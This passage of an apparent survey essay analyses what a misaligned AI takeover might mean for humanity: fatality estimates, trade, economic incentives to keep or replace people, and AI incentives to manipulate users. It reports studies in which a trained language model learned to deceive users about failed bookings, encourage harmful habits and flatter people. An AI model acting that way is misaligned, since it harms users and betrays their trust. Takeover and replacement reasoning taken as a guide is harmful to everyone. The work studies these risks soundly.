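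Finally, Thorstad argues that we learn little about the values an agent could easily have had by reshuffling the ones it has. When someone helps an old lady across the street, we can't conclude that they could easily have robbed her just because we can imagine them with the opposite values.

These objections are convincing against the claim that catastrophe follows from rationality alone, but they are less reassuring about an AI already assumed to be indifferent. Thorstad's concern for other people helps keep him from robbing the bank, and an AI with w at zero has no such concern. He would reply that AIs are unlikely to be like that, since language models understand morality well. When he told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it still refused to give every living human a tumour to speed up its research. But that is evidence about whether AIs will be indifferent,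 and the previous section gave reasons not to rely heavily on models' answers.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out how much of the original claim holds. Power here means the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, and how reliably it can do so. Given two positions, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the one that offers everything the other does and more. If that position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as extra money or energy might, an agent that prefers some outcomes to others is almost certain to choose it, and will take some risk to get it.

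Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so we often cannot say which option gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. Tarsney argues that the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Gaining that much power would close off very few possibilities, because the agent could then bring about almost anything.

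A superintelligence might well be able to take everything easily. If it could, and if it were indifferent to people and had goals that more resources would always advance, it would have good reason to take what people need to live. This reasoning does not apply to an AI that has modest goals or would struggle to defeat people. An AI that slightly prefers people to survive might spare them, depending on how much it would have to give up to do so.

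### The price of keeping people alive

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt discusses what AIs would give up by sparing people. He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. He agrees with Soares that everyone would then die if the AIs had no motive to keep people alive, most likely as a by-product of industrial growth that boiled the oceans or consumed the biosphere.

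But he thinks the AIs could keep people alive while giving up very little. Doing so would probably slow their expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. For an AI that intends to use other galaxies, the main loss from a delay is the resources that move out of reach in the meantime. As a rough illustration, suppose the resources within its reach shrink evenly to nothing over ten billion years. It would then lose one part in 120 billion from a month's delay, and one part in ten billion from a year's. Greenblatt's own estimate of the loss is well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually have.

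How people would live depends on how much the AIs used to spare them. Preserving the Earth's environment would take the most resources, though Greenblatt thinks that even this would probably take less than a billionth of what the AIs had. The AIs could use less by keeping people in shelters while destroying the biosphere. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only about a trillionth.

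If an AI values people's survival at a fraction k of everything else it could have, and sparing them means giving up a fraction c, it spares them when k is greater than c. When c is one billionth and k is one millionth, the AI would spare people even if c were a hundred times larger. The linear model in the previous section, in which people got nothing, does not apply here because one small sacrifice is enough to keep everyone alive.

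Christiano guesses that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of available resources. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Human societies would spend much more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods that they are fairly sure do not exist. If sparing people takes so little, Soares's points about energy and sunlight hold for an AI that does not care at all whether people survive, but not for many AIs that care only a little.

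### When a slight motive would not be enough

An impatient AI might refuse to wait. If it values everything 1% less for each month of delay, it loses 1% of everything by waiting a month, ten million times more than a billionth. Greenblatt adds that impatience would also make a takeover less likely, since much of the value would be gone by the time the AI had won. Such an AI would have more reason to accept a deal with humans.

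Competition between AIs could increase what an AI gives up by sparing people just as sharply. Suppose that two AIs have industries of the same size, and that each industry doubles every month. If one AI pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with a third of the total instead of half. They would lose almost nothing if they both paused, so people's survival might depend on whether the AIs could agree to do so and trust each other to keep the agreement. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doubts there would be long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

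An AI might also have the motive but never act on it. People and organisations are bad at pursuing extremely small priorities unrelated to the rest of what they do. Greenblatt thinks the same failure is plausible but unlikely in AIs.

Deaths during the takeover are a separate problem, because the AI still has opponents at that point. If sparing people raised its risk of failure by one in a million, it would lose an expected millionth of everything, which is a thousand times more than a billionth. A weaker AI would probably kill more people, since it would have fewer other ways to be sure of winning. Failed attempts could also kill people, for instance if one of many rogue AIs started a pandemic. But an AI that needed human allies for a while might spare people to keep those allies.

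Finally, some AIs might want to kill people or, as in the previous section's examples, alter them in ways that are perhaps just as bad. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the state of the humans who happen to be alive.

### Payment from outside

An AI that did not care about people might still spare them if someone else offered it something in return. In the simplest case, the AI spreads through space and might meet aliens who would trade for living humans or for stored scans of human brains. It could keep people or their scans in case this happened.

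A stranger version is acausal trade, in which agents bargain without any contact. Each works out what the other would do and acts expecting the other to reason the same way. For example, a civilisation that had built safe AI could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over, and give resources to the ones that treated people kindly. An AI that really had taken over might then spare people in case it was in one of these simulations.

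Greenblatt thinks it very likely that some powerful beings somewhere care about things like human survival, and that a tiny fraction of them could offer the AI enough in exchange for sparing humans. The AI would also have to take at least some of these bargains seriously, which he admits is not obvious.

Soares accepts that an AI might sell brain scans to aliens, although he counts that as having killed us. He objects that anyone rich enough to pay would have countless other things to buy, and he sees no reason for them to choose humans over, say, giant gold obelisks. A reader commenting on Greenblatt's notes makes a similar point about kind aliens, who would have to regret the loss of humans in particular so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for it. The reader puts the chance of a motive based on aliens at 5% to 10%, and gives about 1% each to trades with humans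 in other branches of history and to preferences that AIs pick up in training.

Greenblatt's argument is stronger because the AI would give up little by sparing humans, so anyone who wanted them spared would have to offer it only slightly more than that in return. But this does not show that anyone would make such an offer, and nobody has evidence about what aliens want. The possibility of a trade is a reason to be less certain of extinction, but relying on it would be unwise.

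### Two estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt puts numbers on all this, conditional on a takeover. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, from whatever source, and a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that such a motive exists and protects people from industrial expansion. He then makes small adjustments. One is for a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning more than one part in a thousand, and another is for the chance that the AIs do not want to expand quickly. His estimates for the different causes of death are:

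| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| AIs that want to kill people, or do something as bad | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases of extinction |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

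The chances of extinction add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points to the expected share of people killed. That brings the expected death toll to about 50% of people, or some four billion. He counts people as dead if the AIs turn them into software, or change them into someone very different, in a way they would not accept.

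John Clark Levin, responding to these estimates, thinks a death toll in the middle of the range is unlikely. His figures cover all outcomes of superintelligence, with or without a takeover. He gives a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1% of people and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers extinction and cases where the AI keeps a tiny fraction of humanity in zoo-like conditions.

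Levin expects about 89% of people to die if there is a takeover. One way to get this figure is to assume that the 29% and the 8% are the takeovers, and that nearly everyone dies in the 29% and half of all people die on average in the 8%. The expected share is then (29 + 4)/37, or 89%. On this reading, almost all the outcomes with few deaths are ones without a takeover.

Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. If they saw that the oceans were going to boil, they would resist desperately, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He also thinks societies can limit the damage from an attack until their defences fail, after which deaths rise very quickly, as they do in a pandemic once hospitals are overwhelmed. He compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone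 on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50%.

The airliner comparison only illustrates the pattern he expects, since the physics of a crash has no bearing on how an AI would behave. His point about resistance is stronger, because it means an AI could not always treat sparing people as a small delay to its building plans. But a sufficiently powerful AI might disarm people before it did anything to the oceans, so the point depends on how capable the AI is when it takes over.

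Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh people's lives against galaxies. When current models defy people, he says, they have usually slipped into a confused or malicious persona, and he expects some future failures to look similar. If an AI failed in that way, a slight motive to spare people might have little effect on its behavior.

The expected death toll depends heavily on Greenblatt's 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people. If that chance were 10%, close to the commenter's figure, and the motive still worked 80% of the time, it would protect people in only 8% of takeovers. Industrial expansion could then kill nearly everyone in most of the rest, and expected deaths could match or exceed Levin's figure. Levin bases his figure instead on doubts that an AI would act on careful calculations and that many people would survive a war with it. About half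 of Greenblatt's expected deaths occur in cases where many people die but humanity does not go extinct, and Levin thinks such cases are rare.

All of these numbers are judgments, since no one has observed a takeover. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He and Levin agree that the gap between their estimates should make little difference to what anyone does about the risk. Greenblatt also points out that people would lose their power over the future even if nobody died in a takeover.

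## When people would be worth keeping for what they produce

An AI that gives human welfare no weight might still keep people alive because they make things it wants. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that this incentive protects people better than most writers on AI risk assume. In his model, a superintelligence gives human welfare no weight and wants as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc to make them, and it can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it.

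If governments can punish theft, and lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc instead of stealing it. If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less, so the AI takes less to keep them. The case is harder when there is a single AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

### Roving and settled bandits

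For that case, Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, whose 1993 article *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* compared two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything a village has, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles in the village and keeps the others out does better by taking only part of each harvest, since villagers who expect to lose everything plant very little.

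If the villagers grow 80 tonnes of grain when he takes half, but only 20 tonnes when he takes nine tenths, he gets 40 tonnes at the lower rate and 18 at the higher. He also has a reason to invest in the village. If he takes half of every harvest, an irrigation ditch that uses one tonne of his grain leaves him better off once it adds more than two tonnes to the harvest. Olson called this kind of stake in other people's productivity an encompassing interest.

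In Thompson's model, the AI can seize everything people have, which brings it S in the first year and a smaller amount s in every later year, because people who have lost everything produce little. Or it can tax them and get T every year. Its patience, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much it values a gain next year relative to the same gain now. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − d) to the AI, and seizing is worth S + ds/(1 − d). The AI therefore prefers to tax when

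d(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The condition becomes 90d ≥ 60, so the AI taxes instead of seizing if d is at least 0.67. With d at 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing is worth 190. With d at 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and seizing is worth 110, so the AI takes everything.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But the discount factor d also depends on how secure the AI's position is. If the AI thinks a rival has a 40% chance of taking its territory each year, d cannot be above 0.6, and the AI will behave like a roving bandit no matter how long it could live.

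Thompson thinks people have some protection even against an AI that gets only one chance to take from them, because they can refuse to produce more than they need to live on. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, so if it wants more, it has to pay in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can neither punish nor escape, and that is too impatient to wait for what they will produce.

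### When the AI would gain more by replacing people

Thompson assumes that T is larger than s, so that a year of taxing people always brings in more than a year after seizing everything. This is reasonable if s is only what ruined people still produce. But an AI that seized everything would also have their land, energy and raw materials. Soares objects that an AI could build better trading partners from the same atoms, which in effect means that s could be large.

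Thompson does not extend the model to cover this objection, but we can. Let s be what the AI can get from the same land and energy without people, and raise it from 10 to 45. The condition is now 55d ≥ 60, so d would have to be at least 1.09. Since d is always below 1, no amount of patience is enough. Seizing brings in 100 in the first year and 45 in every later year, compared with 40 a year from not seizing.

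Patience now works against people. With d at 0.9, the AI gains 105 by replacing them, and with d at 0.99 it gains 555.

The AI might also tax people for a while first. Suppose s starts at 10 and rises by 5 a year as robots improve, and d is 0.95. The AI gains by waiting another year as long as next year's s is below about 37. It would therefore tax people for five years and seize everything in the sixth.

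Refusing to work would not help much either, because the AI could take the land itself. Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing people make, and suggests that people could pay it to limit the damage it does to them, but it is hard to see what they would pay with.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Thompson thinks people would stay useful because of comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at mining zinc, but its computers could be designing spacecraft instead, so it would leave the mining to people.

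Yudkowsky gives an example of the principle. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries have as much to eat as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

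*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the example assumes each country can refuse to trade and live off what it has. A dictator who had conquered Sylvania would still want its people to make hot dogs, because that is the efficient way to use them. But the dictator could keep all of the gain, and Sylvanians who refused to work would face death instead of self-sufficiency.

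The principle also assumes that the workers exist whether or not they trade, which leaves out the cost of keeping them alive. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* illustrates the problem with a horse that can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, and a tractor that can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough should give one to the horse, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles.

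Suppose haulage pays 10 cents per ton-mile, so the horse adds a dollar a day to the farm's income. If its feed, stabling and care cost $1.20 a day, the farmer is better off without it. The horse still has a comparative advantage in ploughing, but that is no longer a reason to keep it.

### What happened to horses

For a long time, new machines created more work for horses. Railways put most long-distance coaches out of business, but passengers and goods still had to get to the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Trains could replace horses in only one kind of work, but cars, lorries and tractors eventually replaced them in almost all of it, and by 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85% from its peak. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep, but not by enough to save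 their jobs. Most of the jobs that remain, such as racing and pony rides, require an actual horse.

Few of these horses went to slaughter at first. In 1940, 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms, and federally inspected meat plants killed only about 6% of that number. Many farmers had grown attached to their animals and kept them after buying a tractor. This suggests horse numbers fell largely because owners stopped replacing the horses that died. An indifferent AI could let the human population shrink the same way, but it would have no such attachment to the people already alive.

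### Human wages after full automation

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo asks what people would earn if computers could do all valuable work and computing power kept growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level without limiting growth. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, and live theatre is probably supplementary.

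Restrepo proves that computers eventually do all of the bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which suggests that people and machines would each specialise. But if people alone did some of the bottleneck work, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold back the whole economy. If all work is a bottleneck, output ends up as

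Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the available computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate everything people do, and A is how much a unit of computing power adds to output. Human work simply adds a little to the total. If a computer can do a bookkeeper's job for $3 an hour, nobody will pay a bookkeeper more than that. People doing supplementary work earn no more than the cost of replacing them either, since otherwise machines would take over that work too.

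Workers' share of income is H/(Q + H), where H is the computing power of human brains and Q is that of computers, so it shrinks towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that computers could one day perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Eight billion brains come to about 10<sup>28</sup>, so workers would earn roughly one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of all income.

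Restrepo also proves that total wages would not fall below their level before automation. If they did, workers could move to a zone without AI and produce as much as they used to. But the zone would need land and energy, and if these are scarce, it would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that income from wages and land together would still rise, and that people own the land. After a takeover, they would not own it, and the AI would decide whether anyone could leave for such a zone.

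Scarce land could push wages below what people need to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard production function,

Y = A L<sup>a</sup> K<sup>b</sup> W<sup>c</sup>

where A is now the level of technology, L is labour, including AI workers, K is capital and W is land. The exponents add up to 1. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of n while land stays fixed, wages change by a factor of n<sup>−c</sup>. With c at 0.1, a millionfold expansion cuts wages by about three quarters unless technology improves fourfold to make up for it. Epoch AI expects technology to keep up for a while but not for ever, because there are physical limits to how good it can get. The essay's rough guess is a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

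When only people work, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and labour becomes scarce again. AI workers remove this floor if they need less energy than people. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and growing its food takes far more, because crops capture little of the sunlight that reaches them. If a computer could do the same work on 50 watts, an indifferent AI would have no reason to feed people for their labour.

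Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, thinks this comparison overlooks that people spend more on services as they get richer, and often want a human to provide them. Even if 85% of the economy went to AI, people might spend the other 15% on things like elder care, therapy and live performance. If at least 30% of that money paid for human labour, workers would still receive at least 4.5% of all spending. He also cites an experiment in which people valued a human-made artwork 44% more when others could not have it, compared with 21% for AI-made art.

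This is a good reason to doubt that human work would disappear while people own much of the wealth. It doesn't apply if an AI owns everything and gives people no weight, because such an AI wouldn't care whether a human made something. Epoch AI's pessimism has a similar limit, as its essay points out. People whose wages were too low to live on could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity, if someone with resources wanted them to or had to pay them.

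### Ants and bees

The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of an older argument about ants. People who expect a superintelligence to take what it wants often say that it wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, replies that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, mending cracks or chasing pests off crops. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, much less than a human cleaner would charge. Humans don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what to do or what they would get for it, but an AI could talk to people.

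Grace shows that a weak creature can still be useful. Even one with no skills can offer to move out of the way, which saves the stronger party the trouble of killing it. But this offer is worth only as much as the trouble it saves, and people can make it only until they have moved. Communication doesn't guarantee trade either. Humans can communicate fairly well with dogs, and they used this ability to breed more obedient dogs. Grace also accepts that the comparison with ants is too favorable to us in one respect, since ants can do things that humans can't, while AI may eventually be able to do everything that people can.

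Some optimists compare people to bees. Bees in 10,000 BC would have had some reason to worry that increasingly powerful humans would wipe them out, but humans turned out to need pollination and now have a strong incentive to protect bees. A far more powerful species may therefore look after a weaker one purely out of self-interest. But this protection depends on pollination being hard to replace, and it applies to colonies more than to individual bees. Beekeepers routinely kill an ageing queen and replace her with a younger one. An AI with a similar interest in people might want a productive population without caring how long any one person lived.

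### Running the machines

The clearest use for living people is to run the infrastructure that an AI depends on. Its computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people still do much of the mining, building and repair work needed to supply them. An AI that killed everyone before machines could do this work would soon stop running. At first it would probably need hundreds of millions of people, because the supply chains are long and the workers in them also need food, housing and care.

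People would be worth keeping for what they produce until robots could build and repair other robots, which might take years or decades. Restrepo's model suggests that the pace at which machines replace people depends on how scarce computing power is. If it is plentiful, people lose each job as soon as the software for it exists. When it is scarce, machines first take the jobs that need the least computing power, and people keep many others for some time after machines could do them. An AI would also have a reason to replace people quickly, since those who run its power stations can switch them off.

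The pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody suggests that even after that, an AI could keep some people as emergency caretakers in case a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse disabled its robots. This arrangement could last indefinitely, but the AI would want as few caretakers as possible, because each one would use resources and might cause trouble. A few thousand would probably be enough to maintain a healthy population. The essayist doubts that this would happen, since a superintelligence could almost certainly design a better backup, such as spare robots in shielded bunkers.

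### People as a source of information

An AI might also want to study people. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* argues that an AI becomes more intelligent by finding new patterns in the world, which its own simulations cannot supply because they only work out the consequences of what it already knows. Human civilisation is the richest known source of such patterns. If an AI that wanted to make paperclips met one that wanted to make screwdrivers, something the first had learned from people could help it win. The essay concludes that the AI would leave people alone, because interfering with them would contaminate the data.

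A critic of the essay questions whether a society of happy, flourishing humans is the best possible source of new patterns. The AI might learn more from people it had forced to be creative, or from organisms it had designed for the purpose. The reply about contamination works only if the AI wants to know how people behave when left alone, and then it would not stop their wars or cure their diseases either.

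How many people the AI would need depends on what it wants to learn. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate how common a trait is to within about one percentage point, and billions more people would add little precision. Studying how whole societies develop would take more people and more time. In either case, each new year of observation would probably teach the AI less than the last, and detailed recordings could eventually replace the people.

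### Turchin's message to future AIs

In *Message to any future AI*, Turchin (2017) lists many possible uses for people. He addresses the list to the AI, assuming it will read what humans have written about AI. He makes only a few rough remarks about how long these uses would last and how many people they would involve, so the estimates here are mostly inferences from the uses.

| Use | How long it might last | How many people it requires |
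|---|---|---|
| Factory work, or sorting rubbish | Until robots do it with fewer resources | Millions at first, then fewer |
| Brains as computers | Until chips do the same work on less energy | Possibly millions |
| Reconstructing human history, to predict what kinds of AI aliens might build | Until the AI has enough data | A sample, or scans of their brains |
| Something to trade with aliens or with a kinder AI | Possibly billions of years | A few people, or scans |
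| Uses the AI has not thought of yet | Indefinitely | A small population, or scans |

The last use is the most interesting because it gives an AI a reason not to destroy people even if it currently has no use for them. Killing people is irreversible, and an AI early in its development might not know what it would want later. Turchin adds that once people were useless, killing them might take more effort than their atoms were worth.

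He also estimates how little the AI would need to keep them. At 10 tonnes per person, a space habitat for all of humanity would have a mass of about 100 billion tonnes, or one part in 60 billion of the Earth's mass. A small group would need a base of several thousand tonnes. Information about humanity would fit into a few milligrams of advanced computer memory.

Turchin presents these figures as reasons to spare people, but they also show how much an AI could save by keeping only a few people or their data. An AI that only wanted to keep its options open would have reason to keep billions of people alive only if it expected some benefit from them that it could not get from scans or from a few thousand living people. Turchin guesses that people are worth at least 1% of all the resources an AI could have, but he does not derive this figure from the uses he lists. He estimates a chance of around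 1% that a message like his would make a dangerous AI safer.

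## When an AI would gain from keeping people predictable and content

People can matter to an AI that has no use for their labour. They might vote to restrict it, build a competitor, or behave in ways that upset its plans. An indifferent AI could therefore gain from keeping them stable. Whether it would depends on what "stable" means and on whether changing people takes fewer resources than working around them.

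### Three meanings of "stable"

People are physically stable if they stay alive and healthy. They are predictable if someone who knows their situation can forecast what they will do. They are politically quiet if they do not organise to change who holds power or how those in power use it.

A population can have some of these qualities without the others. Workers who strike every May are healthy and predictable but not quiet. Heavily sedated patients are quiet and predictable but not healthy. A town of contented inventors might threaten nobody's power and still be impossible to forecast. Contentment is a separate matter again, since frightened people can be as quiet as satisfied ones. (Whether longer lives would make people more stable in any of these ways is the subject of the next section.)

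An AI's goals determine which kind of stability is useful to it. An AI that schedules power stations needs to forecast when people will cook dinner, and it gains nothing if they stop going to political meetings. An AI that voters might restrict would gain from quiet voters, and their health would matter to it only to the extent that it affected their politics. Keeping people manageable mainly means keeping them quiet, though predictability also helps because an AI can prepare for disruptions it can predict.

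### When changing people beats adapting to them

Suppose an AI runs an electricity grid and wants to spend as little as possible. Evening demand is hard to forecast, so it spends 10 a year on spare power stations. It could adapt to people by spending 3 on better forecasts, which would cut spending on spare stations to 5, for a total of 8. Or it could influence people by spending 4 on discounts for keeping regular hours, which would cut spending on spare stations to 1, for a total of 5. Influencing people costs less, so the AI offers the discounts. If it took discounts of 8 to change people's habits, influencing them would cost 9 in total, and the AI would improve its forecasts instead.

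People's welfare plays no part in this calculation. The influence need not be bad for them, since anyone can ignore a discount. But if a lie worked as well as the discounts and took only 1, an indifferent AI would prefer the lie unless lying put its other plans at risk.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this idea precise with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over something if it can affect that thing and doing so changes how well it achieves its goal. In one example, a recommender system chooses posts to show a user and earns a reward for every click. The posts affect clicks directly, because the user clicks on what interests them. They also affect clicks through the user's opinions, because reading posts changes what the user wants to read next.

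Let U be the number of clicks and O the user's opinions. The recommender has an instrumental control incentive over the opinions if, for some selection of posts d,

E[U<sub>O(d)</sub>] ≠ E[U]

The right-hand side is the number of clicks the system expects when it behaves optimally. The left-hand side is the number it would expect if it showed the same posts to a user with the opinions that selection d would have produced. Suppose a user would click on 30% of the posts when calm and 50% of the same posts when angry. The difference of 20 percentage points comes entirely from the user's mood, so a system that can make the user angry has an incentive to do it.

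This definition leaves out side effects. If the posts also kept users awake at night, but tiredness had no effect on clicks, the system would damage their sleep without any incentive to do so. The definition also leaves out anything the system cannot change, such as the opinions users held before they arrived.

A recommender can raise its score by predicting people better or by making them easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest that emotional users may be easier to predict. If so, the system would gain from showing posts that provoke strong emotions, which would make users predictable but not calm. One remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model expects from the original user, so that it gains nothing by changing the user. The diagrams show whether an incentive can exist, but not how strong it is.

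### Incentives that training may or may not bring out

A system can have an incentive that it would never learn to act on, however long it trained. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call such an incentive hidden. They built a simulated news service to see what might lead a system to act on one. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users with little interest in the articles they saw came back less often.

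Under ordinary training, the recommender learned only to predict the next click. In other runs, the researchers trained 20 recommenders side by side and replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best every ten steps. They still measured success by accuracy, but this kind of selection favours any recommender whose users have become easier to predict, whatever the reason.

Over 20 trials, selection produced more accurate recommenders and made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a system has to be fairly capable before it can exploit this kind of incentive. Moving recommenders between groups of users, so that none could benefit from the changes it had made, worked in simpler tests but not in this one.

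The audience usually became predictable because users drifted away until only one type was left. Wanting a predictable population would likewise give an AI no reason to keep the unpredictable people in it.

Krueger and colleagues show in a simulation that a new training method can lead a system to exploit an existing incentive, even if nobody changes its goal. They built the influence on users into the simulation, so its results do not measure how much real news services change their readers.

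### Changing what people want

An AI can also make people easier to satisfy by changing their preferences. In an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a man called Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first time an AI shows him one, he rates the experience at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at 100. If leaving Bob alone scores zero, then n rounds of conspiracy theories score

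−100 + 100(n − 1)

The total is negative over one round, zero over two and positive over three or more. An AI that plans at least three rounds ahead and wants Bob to be as satisfied as possible at each moment will convert him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first after switching. If an AI can get a higher average score after changing the person's preferences than it ever could without changing them, then any AI that plans far enough ahead does best by changing them. The AIs in these examples have people's satisfaction as their goal. An indifferent AI would want people satisfied only if satisfied people interfered with it less, but in that case the same reasoning would apply.

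Planning further ahead can also discourage some kinds of influence. Clickbait wins extra clicks today, but users who feel cheated trust the service less, so a recommender that plans for the long run may avoid it. Similarly, a patient superintelligence would have more reason to make lasting changes and less reason to use tricks that people would come to resent.

In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging good habits, so it supports her bad habits, leaving her truly satisfied but less healthy.

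The obvious solution of having the AI serve the preferences people start with gives it a reason to stop those preferences from changing. If Bob already believed conspiracy theories when the AI learned his preferences, it would keep supplying them and try to win him back if he began to have doubts, which would make him very predictable. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims for an AI whose users' preferences can change, and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or makes the AI too cautious to be of much use.

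### Evidence from chatbots

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to act on an incentive of this kind. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, to get good ratings from simulated users. Some users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft. Others asked for help with a booking, which failed because of an error they could not see. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage users to give in to these temptations and to report that failed bookings had gone through.

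The researchers then varied the share of therapy users who would reward bad advice. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to identify them from information about their character. It encouraged their bad habits and gave everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before.

Attempts to correct the behaviour had mixed results. Adding examples of safe conduct did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

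Of the studies discussed here, this one shows the effect of an incentive most clearly, because the model behaved well until the researchers began to reward it for good ratings. But the users were simulated, and the researchers decided what would please them.

Studies of real people show more about how chatbots affect their users than about why chatbots behave as they do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who got the flattering one rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot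 more and were keener to use it again.

Because the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random, we can be fairly confident that the flattery caused these differences. Cheng and colleagues infer that developers have little motive to remove flattery, since users like it and come back for it, but they did not test whether any developer acts on this. Their results also count against the idea that flattery pacifies people, because it made participants fonder of the chatbot and less inclined to make peace with the people they had quarrelled with.

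People may come to depend on a flattering AI over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. One study followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks, and by the end they were nearly as likely to go to a flattering AI for personal advice as to close friends and family.

A four-week trial with 981 people, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), also measured emotional dependence. According to a summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. Heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more.

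In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million of users' conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from December 2025. They used Claude models to flag conversations that might distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that should reflect the user's own values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Some users sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude, then regretted it because the words did not feel like their own. In a separate sample of conversations rated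 by users, the risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why.

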